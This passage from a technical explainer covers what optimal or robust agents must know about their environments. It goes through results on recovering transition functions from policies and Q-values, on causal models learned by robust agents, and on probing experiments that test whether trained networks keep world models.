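We can use this limit to estimate how many reward functions an observer would need. The optimal policies for K reward functions have at most m^(nK) combinations, so they provide at most K × n log₂ m bits. Suppose the observer wants b bits about each free parameter, which roughly means narrowing its range by a factor of 2ᵇ. There are nm(n − 1) parameters, so

K ≥ m(n − 1)b / log₂ m.

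For 20 states and 5 actions, learning each probability to b bits requires K, the number of reward functions, to be at least about 41b. Learning each probability to 7 bits, or to within about a hundredth of its original range, would take at least about 287 reward functions.

This counting estimate assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, deterministic and without memory, and that its rewards depend only on the state. It also assumes that the observer starts with no knowledge that links the 1,900 parameters. If the observer knew which five outcomes each action could have in each state, there would be 400 free parameters and the minimum would fall to about 9b.

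The true number can be much higher, because different goals often reveal the same information. If each goal tests whether one unknown probability is above a threshold chosen in advance, K goals distinguish only K + 1 intervals, so learning the probability to 7 bits takes 127 goals. An observer who chose each threshold after seeing the previous answer would need only 7 goals, because each one could halve the remaining interval.

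### When every reward function is not enough

In some environments, even the optimal policies for all state-based rewards do not determine the transition probabilities. Suppose the engineer can also send a worn machine to a careless contractor, who overhauls half the machines and runs the rest for a day. Since a day of running cracks one worn machine in ten, a machine comes back sound, worn or cracked with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05.

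When rewards depend only on the state, the value of using the contractor is the average of the values of overhauling the machine and running it. An average can't exceed both values, so the contractor is never strictly the best choice. The same would be true if the contractor overhauled 80% of the machines. An observer who saw the optimal policy for every reward function could conclude that the contractor's results were some mixture of the other two actions' results, but couldn't tell an even mixture from an 80:20 one. A list of all the tied actions wouldn't help either, because the contractor would tie with the other two actions in exactly the same cases under either mixture.

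If the transition probabilities are random, an action is rarely an exact mixture of two others. But an action that is a mixture of three others can't be strictly best either, and such actions can be common in small environments. With three states, four actions and a uniform prior over transition functions, the chance that one action is a mixture of the others is one in three in each state. With 20 states and five actions, the chance is zero.

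Environments with only two states are an even clearer case. Suppose a machine is either working or broken. If working earns more than being broken, the best action in each state is the one most likely to lead to a working machine, however large the difference in reward and however heavily the agent discounts the future. If being broken earns more, the best action is the one most likely to lead to a broken machine. Apart from ties, there are only two optimal policies, so even infinitely many reward functions reveal only which action is most likely and which is least likely to lead to a working machine from each state. With two actions, the first reward function provides 2 bits and the rest add nothing. If a repair is more likely to succeed than the alternative, the observer never learns whether it succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.6.

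In an early draft of *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster say that a world model provably can't be recovered from policies alone when the goals aren't sequences. They cite Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues, which covers only goals about the next state. The examples above show that policies can also be insufficient when rewards accumulate over time.

Rewards that depend on actions can overcome this limitation. If the contractor offered a discount, the engineer would sometimes strictly prefer the contractor. The smallest discount that makes the engineer switch depends on how many machines the contractor overhauls, so an observer who knew the values of the other two actions could work out the exact mixture from that discount. Harwood and colleagues leave such rewards to future work.

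### Why values reveal more than choices

An agent's choices show only which action has the highest value, but many agents also store estimates of the values themselves. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For a goal g whose reward arrives with the next state,

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M_g(s′), where M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)

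and the sum is over s′. Here V_g(s′) is the value of following the policy from s′, which is the average of the Q-values there, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. An observer who knows the Q-values, the policy, the rewards and the discount factor can therefore calculate every M_g(s′). Only the transition probabilities P are unknown, and they appear in linear equations.

For example, suppose an agent's policy is to leave every machine stopped, which keeps its state unchanged. With γ = 0.9, let the first goal give a reward of 0 for each day a machine is sound, 1 for each day it is worn and 2 for each day it is cracked. Reaching these states is then worth 0, 10 and 20. If the Q-value of overhauling a worn machine is 0, and the observer knows that each action has only one possible outcome, the overhaul must produce a sound machine.

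Random outcomes need more equations. The Q-value of running a worn machine for a day is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, but probabilities of 0.45 for sound and 0.55 for cracked would also give 11. A second goal, which pays 1 for each day the machine is sound, makes a sound machine worth 10 and a worn or cracked one worth 0. Running a worn machine has a Q-value of 0 for this goal, so the probability of "sound" must be 0. The first equation then gives 0.9 for worn and 0.1 for cracked. The policy in this example is poor for both goals, but the method works for any known policy.

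### One goal for deterministic environments

One goal is enough to pin down an environment if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state and every state has a different value. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the equation for Q-values to find the value of the next state, then looks up which state has that value. If the values of every two states differ by more than δ, the method still identifies each next state when all errors in the values are below δ/(2/γ + 2), which is about 0.24δ for a discount factor γ of 0.9. In a small test environment, the method predicted every transition correctly when the values were precise, and it tolerated larger errors when the gaps between values were larger.

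Adamczyk leaves open which reward functions give every state a different value. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that almost all do, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume among all reward functions. But the exceptions include many rewards that people use. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same optimal value, so the agent's Q-values can't show which of them a move leads to. Adding a little random noise to the reward of every state removes such ties. Adamczyk instead suggests using several value functions, since each one narrows the possible next states.

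Alexander Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis contains a result that doesn't require Q-values for individual actions. As Letcher and colleagues describe it, the optimal state values for n goals, each of which rewards a different state, determine a deterministic environment up to relabelling. To see how this can work, suppose the agent earns 1 for each day it spends in a target state. Its best plan is to get there as fast as possible, so a state d steps away is worth γᵈ times as much as the target. We can therefore read off from the values which states are one step from each target and whether the agent can stay at the target. This gives a complete map of the possible moves, but it doesn't show which action makes which move.

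The same method fails when outcomes are random. The careless contractor is never strictly the best choice, so changing its mixture of outcomes from even to 80:20 doesn't change the optimal value of any state under any state-based reward. It does change the Q-value of choosing that contractor, so Q-values can distinguish the two mixtures.

### How many goals random outcomes need

For environments with n states and random outcomes, Letcher and colleagues prove that exact Q-values for n goals determine every transition probability, for almost every set of n reward functions. Their related theorem reduces the number of goals to n − 1, because probabilities add to 1. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, so 19 goals supply 19 × 100 = 1,900 Q-values, one for each free parameter. With fewer goals, other transition functions would fit the same Q-values if every next state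 were possible.

Fewer goals are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. If each has at most N, then N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 are enough when the observer doesn't. In the random environment that Richens and colleagues used, each action has at most five outcomes, so four or nine goals are enough instead of 19. These results again hold for almost every choice of reward functions.

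Varying the policy or the discount factor doesn't replace varying the reward. Suppose an action leads to one of three permanent states, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 a day. Probabilities of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an average reward of 1 a day, so they lead to the same Q-values under every policy and every discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that some environments with four or more states have this ambiguity whatever single reward function the agent uses.

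With approximate Q-values, the observer still recovers a deterministic environment exactly if the errors for each action, summed over all goals, are below Δ/(2(1 + γm)). Here m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest total difference in M_g between any two states. No method can guarantee recovery once the errors reach Δ/2.

If outcomes are random, errors in the Q-values lead to errors in the recovered transition probabilities. Suppose each goal rewards one state and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. For γ = 0.9, a total error of 0.01 in an action's Q-values then leads to a total error of at most 0.037 in its transition probabilities. An error this small requires very accurate Q-values, because each action's Q-values add up to 10 across the goals and 0.01 is only 0.1% of that. When the policy depends on the goal, the error in the probabilities can be much larger, and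 for a few combinations of environment, policy and discount factor the equations have no unique solution.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

To apply the idea to neural networks, Letcher and colleagues start with a guess at the transition function and adjust it to agree with the agent's Q-values as closely as possible. They call this P-learning. When the Q-values don't determine a unique model, the result depends on the initial guess. In versions of a four-room grid, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

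They also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The only goals were to bring the fingertip close to one of four points. The agents' Q-values were inaccurate, with an error equal to 57% of a standard measure of their variation, but the corresponding error in the recovered model was only 0.012%. Planning with this model produced nearly optimal policies for three new goals, including reaching a particular joint velocity. Larger and better-trained networks that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

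Their theorems for continuous environments with this kind of reward require infinitely many goals, so the success with four goals suggests that these conditions are stricter than necessary in practice. One likely reason is that P-learning relies on the relationships between the Q-values of neighbouring states, which can be accurate even when the values themselves are not. The method also benefited from using the exact reward formula and assuming that the arm moved deterministically.

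These experiments show that training on a few goals can leave an agent with detailed information about its environment, but not that good performance requires it. An agent can act optimally without storing any Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues exclude such agents from their results. When we can observe only an agent's choices, the limit of n log₂ m bits per reward function still applies.

In the table, "almost any" excludes only sets of reward functions with zero volume, and all Q-values and state values are exact.

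| What the observer knows | Goals | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | One state-based reward | n log₂ m bits, if the prior is symmetric between actions |
| Optimal policies | K state-based rewards | At most K × n log₂ m bits |
| Optimal policies | Every state-based reward | In some environments, only part of the transition function |
| Choices of a near-optimal agent | Deep composite goals | Approximate transition probabilities |
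| Optimal state values, deterministic environment | One reward for each of the n states | The possible moves, up to relabelling |
| Q-values, deterministic environment | Almost any single reward | The whole transition function |
| Q-values, at most N outcomes per action | Almost any 2N − 1 rewards, or N − 1 if the possible outcomes are known | The whole transition function |
| Q-values, any finite environment | Almost any n − 1 rewards | The whole transition function |
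| Q-values for every policy and discount factor | One reward | In some environments, only part of the transition function |

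## Varying the environment as well as the goal

An agent's environment can vary as well as its task. A factory, for example, may switch to a new supplier, coolant or oil. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned the causal structure of its environment, even if its task never changes.

Suppose an engineer inspects bearings and earns 1 for rejecting a worn one or passing an unworn one. A gauge shows whether each bearing runs hot or cool. Under normal conditions, the probabilities are:

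| | Hot | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Unworn | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A hot bearing is worn with probability 0.7 and a cool one with probability 0.1, so the engineer should reject hot bearings and pass cool ones. This holds whether wear causes heat through friction or heat causes wear by breaking down the oil.

Now suppose someone deliberately heats every bearing while it runs. If heat causes wear, 70% of the bearings will be worn and the engineer should reject them all. If wear causes heat, only 40% will be worn, as before, and the engineer should pass them all. To choose correctly, the engineer has to know which causes which. If someone instead cooled every bearing, 10% would be worn if heat causes wear and 40% if wear causes heat, so the engineer should pass them all either way. A new environment, like a new goal, requires the engineer to know something only if the best action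 depends on it.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt represent the task as a causal Bayesian network with two extra nodes, one for the agent's decision and one for its payoff. They change the environment through local interventions, which alter one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others. Setting a bearing's temperature to "hot" or raising it by ten degrees is a local intervention, but making it depend on wear is not. If wear already depended on temperature, that change would create a loop, so an observer would need to know the causal structure in advance to tell whether the change was possible.

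A mixture of interventions picks one at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force, but it can't practise under the new conditions first. The observer knows the payoffs and the list of variables, which must include every common cause of any two variables on it. The task must have no single policy that is best in every environment, since such a policy would require no knowledge. The decision also must not influence any variable that affects the payoff. Inspection meets this condition because rejecting a bearing doesn't wear it out.

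Under these assumptions, if an agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence its payoff, including those that matter only because the agent sees them. The theorem covers almost all environments. The exceptions have zero volume and include cases where a variable changes the spread of a payoff but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

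### Finding causes from changes of decision

The observer can find out how cooling affects wear as follows:

1. Cover the gauge and announce that someone has cooled every bearing. The engineer passes them all.
2. Find an intervention that reverses this decision. If someone makes every bearing worn, the engineer rejects them all.
3. Announce a mixture, in which each bearing is cooled with probability q and made worn with probability 1 − q. Vary q to find the value q* at which the engineer switches.
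4. At q*, passing and rejecting are equally good, so half the bearings must be worn. If p is the probability that a cooled bearing is worn, then q*p + (1 − q*) = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/(2q*).

If the engineer switches at q* = 0.56, p is 0.1, and if at 0.83, p is 0.4. The observer then repeats the procedure for heated bearings. If the engineer rejects these, the mixture has to include unworn bearings instead, and the condition becomes q*p = 1/2. A probability of 0.7 for heated bearings and 0.1 for cooled ones shows that heat causes wear, while 0.4 for both shows that it has no effect.

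To check whether wear causes heat, the observer uncovers the gauge and announces that a proportion r of the bearings have been made worn and the rest unworn. If wear doesn't affect heat, the gauge is uninformative, so the engineer starts rejecting bearings at r = 1/2 whatever the reading. If wear does cause heat, the engineer starts rejecting hot bearings at r = 2/9 and cool ones only at r = 6/7. From those two values, the observer can work out that 87.5% of worn bearings and 25% of unworn ones run hot.

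The observer can then work backwards along a chain of causes. Suppose heat causes wear, and a blocked oil line may cause heat. With the line blocked, the engineer's switch shows that 64% of bearings are worn. If the line affects wear only through heat, the probability h that a blocked line makes a bearing hot satisfies 0.7h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.64, so h = 0.9. To check that the line has no separate effect on wear, the observer holds heat fixed and varies the line. When a variable has more than two values, an intervention can merge all but one of them, so the observer can solve for one unknown probability at a time.

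A single task is therefore enough, but it may require a very large number of environments. To identify the direct causes of each variable, the proof involves fixing all the others in every possible combination. With 20 yes-or-no variables and no prior knowledge of the structure, that is 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10 million combinations.

### Near-optimal agents

Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's regret, measured as a difference, is at most δ under every mixture, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. For example, an engineer with a regret of at most 0.05 must switch when the share of worn bearings is between 47.5% and 52.5%. If p = 0.1 for cooled bearings, the observer's estimate will then be between 0.05 and 0.14.

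At this level of accuracy, the recovered network may lack arrows for some weak causes. If 38% of cooled bearings and 42% of heated ones were worn, the observer could get the same estimate for both and would then have to leave out the arrow from heat to wear.

*Proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on LessWrong, identifies three further assumptions that the approximate proof seems to make without stating. The agent must not choose at random, its regret must be at most δ after every observation, not just on average, and it must make the same switches as an optimal agent, at slightly shifted points. The inspection example doesn't need the last assumption, because the observer can use the fraction of values of q for which the engineer rejects, even if the engineer switches back and forth near q*. The assumption could matter more for agents with many actions.

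### Which assumptions can be relaxed

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what agents do, such as repairing a machine. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove without it that robust agents must learn the causal model.

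Removing this assumption requires other assumptions, most clearly in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025). There, the observer must already know which variables the decision directly influences, and with what probabilities, and the agent must be exactly optimal. The observer can then recover the rest of the network and use it to find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

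Another LessWrong post, *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem gives the agent a description of each intervention. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder. An agent that can do this could also cope with an announced change by ignoring the announcement, so it must have learned the same causal model. This answers the objection, but an agent may be unable to cope with unannounced changes if its observations don't reveal them in time.

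Like the results about goals, the theorem concerns behaviour and not internal structure. The post adds that the recovered network depends on the observer's choice of variables. An observer who questioned a doctor about salt intake and blood pressure would recover a different network from one who questioned the same doctor about diet and life expectancy. At most one of the two networks could match how the doctor thinks.

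### Why new goals require less than new environments

Richens and colleagues combine this theorem with their own and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the four probabilities in the inspection table are part of a transition function, and are the chances of each combination of wear and heat tomorrow if the engineer runs a particular machine today. An agent that knows the whole transition function can plan optimally for any goal. But the function usually doesn't determine whether tomorrow's heat causes tomorrow's wear or the reverse, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which is right.

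What the agent must learn about cause and effect depends partly on the actions available to it. If the engineer could heat the bearing directly while running the machine, the transition function would have separate entries for that action. The probability of wear in those entries would be 0.7 if heat causes wear and 0.4 if it doesn't, and goals that depended on this difference would force the agent to learn it. The transition function therefore contains some causal information, and Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much.

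Conversely, Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision for any payoff that depends on its variables. An engineer who can inspect bearings under every intervention therefore has the information to do other jobs that depend on the same variables. But the theorem doesn't imply that the engineer has learned about variables that don't influence the inspection payoff, and a different goal might depend on those variables.

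The original theorem doesn't cover goals that take several steps, because it excludes decisions that affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper extends the method to such goals by treating two consecutive days as a single network, in which yesterday's action is an ordinary variable. Under their assumptions, the observer can recover both the transition function and the causal relations between variables on the same day.

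If an engineer's training data contain only the four probabilities, no learning method can guarantee the right decision about heated bearings without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to a new environment can therefore involve a hidden causal discovery problem. Gauge readings from altered conditions can help, even if nobody records which bearings are worn. For example, if the factory wears down every bearing and the proportion of hot readings rises from 50% to 87.5%, wear must cause heat.

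### What neither kind of variety requires

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions in three levels: what tends to occur together, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even knowing exactly how each action affects the next state is not, in general, enough to answer counterfactual questions.

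For example, suppose an engineer can lubricate a worn machine with grease or oil before running it. With either one, the machine cracks that day with probability 0.1. Hidden conditions, drawn afresh each day, determine whether it would crack with each lubricant. Here are two mechanisms that would produce these probabilities:

| Hidden conditions | Shared weakness | Separate weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
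| Cracks with either lubricant | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cracks only with grease | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cracks only with oil | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cracks with neither | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the engineer uses grease and the machine cracks. Oil would certainly have cracked it too if the mechanism is a shared weakness, but would certainly have prevented the crack if the weaknesses are separate. Under both mechanisms, the probability of a crack is 0.1 with either lubricant, so every policy has the same expected payoff. The mechanisms also have the same causal network, and no intervention on its variables can distinguish them. An agent can therefore be optimal for every goal and under every such intervention without knowing which mechanism the machine has. A task could require the engineer to say whether oil would have prevented the crack, but nobody could check the answer against the outcome, because the machine gets only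 one lubricant each day.

The effects of actions sometimes limit the possible answers. If each lubricant led to a crack with probability 0.9, then on at least 80% of days the machine would crack whichever one the engineer used. If a greased machine cracked, the probability that it would also have cracked with oil would therefore be at least 8/9. Nayebi also notes an exception for deterministic environments, where the transition function gives the exact result of every action in every state. If the state included the hidden conditions, the engineer could look up what oil would have done.

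### Kinds of variety in order

From the least demanding to the most, an optimal agent must know:

1. **For one task in one environment**, only the differences between posteriors that change its best action.
2. **For a separating set of tasks**, the whole posterior over the present state.
3. **For goals whose best actions depend closely on every transition probability**, the transition function.
4. **For one suitable task under every mixture of local interventions**, the causal structure of the variables that influence its payoff.

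Counterfactuals lie beyond all four, except where the other knowledge already determines them.

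## Checking whether trained networks keep a world model

The theorems depend on how well an agent performs, regardless of how it was produced. A trained network has limited capacity and learns from a limited number of examples, in small steps that may stop short of the best policy. So it may perform some tasks badly and lack information they require. It may also keep information that no task requires, because nothing in its training removed it. An experiment therefore counts against the theory only if a network does well on tasks that separate two states but doesn't represent the difference between them. The extraction experiment in the 20-state environment couldn't test this, because its agents had explicit models by design.

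### Decoding the state from a network's activations

Researchers usually test for a world model with a probe, a simple function, often linear, that predicts some feature of the world from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). They run the trained network on many inputs, record its activations, fit the probe on some of the inputs, and score it on the rest. For numerical features the score is usually R², the share of the feature's variance that the predictions explain. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

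A high score shows that the activations contain the feature, but the input may have contained it just as plainly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

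(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling matters because no network can contain more information than the posterior. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several studies, then tested them on studies in which sampling error made up more of the variation. The score of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the network still held about 80% of the information available in the data. The missing 20% isn't evidence against the theory, because the training task required only a good estimate of the effect.

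Garg also worked out floors for well-known probes. For places around the world, the letter sequences in a place's name give an R² of 0.61, and probes of the language model Llama-2 recover most of the remaining gap. Other results vary widely. The scores below are R² for New York and accuracy for the rest:

| What the probe decodes | Floor | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Positions within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
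| Othello board as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after fitting to number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender and other attributes of a chatbot's user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The Othello rows concern a network trained only on lists of moves. The floor is the score obtained by knowing who placed each disc but ignoring the rule that later moves flip discs. A linear probe that labels discs as black or white scores below this floor, but one that labels them as "mine" or "theirs" is almost perfect. Either set of labels can be converted into the other by knowing whose turn it is, so the activations contained the board even though the black-and-white probe failed to recover it. The training task also depends on the "mine" and "theirs" labels, because the legal moves depend only on which discs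 belong to the player about to move.

For the language models, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the activations with fixed word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other. Predicting a place's coordinates from the average of the vectors for the words in its name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 for Llama-2-7B. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, and a predictor given only the country reaches 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between true latitudes and those decoded from Llama-2 was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training data, every representation gave worse predictions for that continent than guessing the average.

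Predicting the next word rarely depends on where a town lies within its country. The training tasks therefore barely distinguish between such positions, so the theory would lead us to expect at most a coarse map. Barenholtz concludes that decoding can't establish that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

Probes also can't show whether a network uses the features they find. To check this, researchers can alter the activations that encode a feature and see whether the output changes accordingly. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) added such interventions to their probes for object positions and concluded that language models encode a linear model of space.

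### How many tasks make a state decodable

The closest match between theorem and experiment comes from Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Their agent receives noisy, distorted measurements of a hidden point with D coordinates. For each of N flat boundaries, it must report the probability that the point lies beyond the boundary. They prove that the agent's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point if these conditions hold:

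- there are at least D tasks, and their boundaries face in enough directions to span all D dimensions;
- the measurements contain some noise;
- the reported probabilities are correct.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the agent has seen four measurements, so its estimate of each coordinate has a standard error of 0.1. One task is to give the probability that the first coordinate is above 0. If the correct answer is 0.84, the estimate must be one standard error above 0, at 0.1. If the correct answer for the second coordinate is 0.5, the estimate there is 0, so the two answers together determine the agent's estimate of the point, (0.1, 0).

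These tasks can separate a continuum of posteriors because the training penalty is a logarithmic score, so each task can replace infinitely many threshold tasks. Without noise, every correct answer would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only which side of the boundary the point is on. With fewer than D tasks, the point's position along at least one direction affects no answer, so the agent can forget it.

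Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward from step to step, and GPT-2-style transformers. With two coordinates, they fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. The recurrent networks' median R² was 0.96, almost the same as when the probe was fitted on the whole plane. With more coordinates, results were poor with fewer than D tasks and improved from that point on. The transformers did almost perfectly once they had D tasks, but the recurrent networks improved more gradually when D was large. Extra noise in training also improved the probes' results, even though the networks then classified fewer points correctly.

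The networks kept the estimate when the tasks were separating and mostly lost it when they weren't. The loss is the more informative result. A network's outputs are linear functions of its internal state, passed through an S-shaped curve. Once it answers D suitable tasks well, a linear probe can nearly reconstruct the point from those outputs, so the probe's success follows almost directly from good performance. Networks with too few tasks didn't have to lose the rest of that information, but training still failed to preserve it in a form the probe could read.

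### What reward and prediction each leave out

Agents that learn from rewards show a similar pattern. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate Q-values from histories and measured the mutual information between their memories and the belief state. During training, the memories came to carry more information about the variables that mattered for control and less about the others. The networks moved towards the smaller memory that the theory permits, although they weren't explicitly trained to do so.

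*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 study of a simulated jet engine, compares reward and prediction as sources of knowledge about the world. The engine slowly wears, but the agent can't see the wear. A layer of dust and deposits, called fouling, hides it, and maintenance clears the fouling. The researchers trained one network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with JEPA, a method in which a network learns to predict its own summaries of data instead of the raw data. They then probed both networks for the engine's true state.

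The reward-trained network tracked the fouling, which its policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. The prediction-trained network recovered the wear better but did not track the fouling. Neither objective produced a full model, and there is little reason to think that either was separating. When the researchers trained a network by prediction, froze it, and then trained a policy on top, the result contained more information about wear but only matched the reward-trained agent's performance. The extra information apparently didn't help earn that reward, so the theory allows the reward-trained network to lack it. JEPA can also miss details, because a network that predicts summaries isn't penalized for losing what the summaries omit.

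The study's combined recipe does have a practical advantage. Several policies can use the same frozen network, so a later task that depends on wear wouldn't have to start from a network that had discarded information about wear.

### Seven tasks on one map

In most experiments, the world and the tasks change together. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the world fixed and varied the tasks. The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with a random identification number that reveals nothing about where it is. Small transformers learned to complete queries such as "the distance between city 865 and city 4879 is". The seven tasks were:

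| Task | What the network had to work out |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline through several cities |
| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross |

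Although the networks were never given the cities' coordinates, a linear probe could recover them with an R² close to 1 from a network trained on any single task except crossing. The representation's form varied by task, with thin threads for distance, a two-dimensional sheet for angle and separate clusters for compass. It settled within about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving long afterwards.

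The theory should predict that even one of Park's tasks makes a network separate the cities, except perhaps very close neighbours in the coarser tasks, because each task is really a large family of questions. For example, a network that gives the distance from one city to each of the other 5,074 can't confuse it with a different city, because the two cities' distances to at least some of the others differ. But a single task doesn't fix the map's coordinate frame. Distances stay the same if we rotate or reflect the whole map, and triangle areas stay the same even if we stretch the map to twice its width and squash it to half its height.

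A linear probe can supply structure itself, because it can rotate, stretch and squash the network's representation until it fits the true coordinates. A network trained on areas could therefore store a badly distorted map and still get a perfect probe score. The score shows that the activations contain a map up to such a distortion, but not that the network could compute the distance between two cities.

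Networks trained only on the crossing task had accuracy close to chance, but they learned it when it was combined with any other task. Park suggests that the other task provided coordinates that the network could then use for crossing. The theory doesn't cover networks that perform their task badly, so this failure doesn't contradict it. But the failure shows that training on a task can fail to produce a map even when any agent that is good at the task must have one.

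### Do more tasks leave fewer workable representations?

Park then compared the networks with one another, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA takes the inner product of the activations for every pair of cities, after centring them. This gives one large table per network, K and L, and the score is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom line scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged.

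Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even if they had no task in common. For networks with no shared tasks, average CKA levelled off near 0.85 in the later layers with two or three tasks, but was still rising at three in an earlier layer. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, a recognizable world map appeared in the main directions of its activity, without a probe to look for coordinates.

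These results bear on the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 to explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks should become more alike. Vafidis and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their theorem, that networks converge because diverse tasks lead them to represent the same underlying variables.

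Part of the hypothesis is true by definition, since adding a task can never enlarge the set of memories that work perfectly for every task. But the set stops shrinking once the tasks are separating. In Park's experiment, almost any single task already forced the network to tell the cities apart, and distances determined the map except for its position, orientation and whether it was mirrored. Yet networks trained on distance alone had the most unusual geometry. The later convergence therefore depends less on which representations could work than on which ones training produces.

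Park calls the evidence partial because all the networks had the same architecture. Some of the extra similarity could come from more varied training data. Every network saw 42 million examples in total, but each task had one million distinct examples, so a network trained on two tasks saw twice as many distinct examples as a network trained on one.

CKA can also mislead on its own. Suppose the cities are spread equally and independently from east to west and from north to south. Stretching one copy of the map threefold from east to west loses no information, but lowers its CKA with the original from 1 to 0.78. Deleting the north-south coordinate instead lowers it to 0.71. The two scores are close, even though a network with the stretched map could still answer every question about the original, while a network with the other map would have no north-south information.

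For large models, the evidence of convergence depends heavily on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues narrow the claim to agreement about which items are close neighbours. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that model size and picking the best-matching layers can inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for the scores that unrelated representations would get, CKA largely stopped increasing with model size, but agreement about neighbours still increased. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that CKA in language models still increases with size when the data are prepared as Huh and colleagues did, so whether the overall geometry converges remains open.

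Similarity also depends on the stage of computation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently.

None of this tests the convergence theorem for minimal memories, because the theorem allows any relabelling and CKA doesn't. A high CKA also doesn't show that two networks keep a full world model, since both could lack the same important distinction and still score 1. For language models, we can't say whether the training tasks are separating, because nobody has a list of the decisions that the training texts require.

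### Trying a network on something new

A third kind of test checks how the network handles new material. Park added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic and continued training the seven-task network on queries about them. The new queries came from one task at a time, mixed with some of the old data. If the network used a single map for every task, learning where Atlantis was for one task should have been enough for all of them.

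This worked for some tasks. When the network learned about Atlantis through angles, it improved on Atlantis queries across all the tasks, but when it learned through distances, it could use the new cities only for distances. Combining distance with another task did worse than using the other task alone. With distance included, a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as without it. The location of Atlantis did not cause the problem, since a network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else.

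The network had enough information to locate Atlantis from its distances to known cities. But only the distance task required information about the new cities, and an agent can be optimal for that task without making this information available to the other six. The theory therefore did not predict that the network would add Atlantis to its shared map. The experiment shows that a network can have a shared map and still fail to add new cities to it, so a test with new material measures how the network learns as well as what it has already learned.

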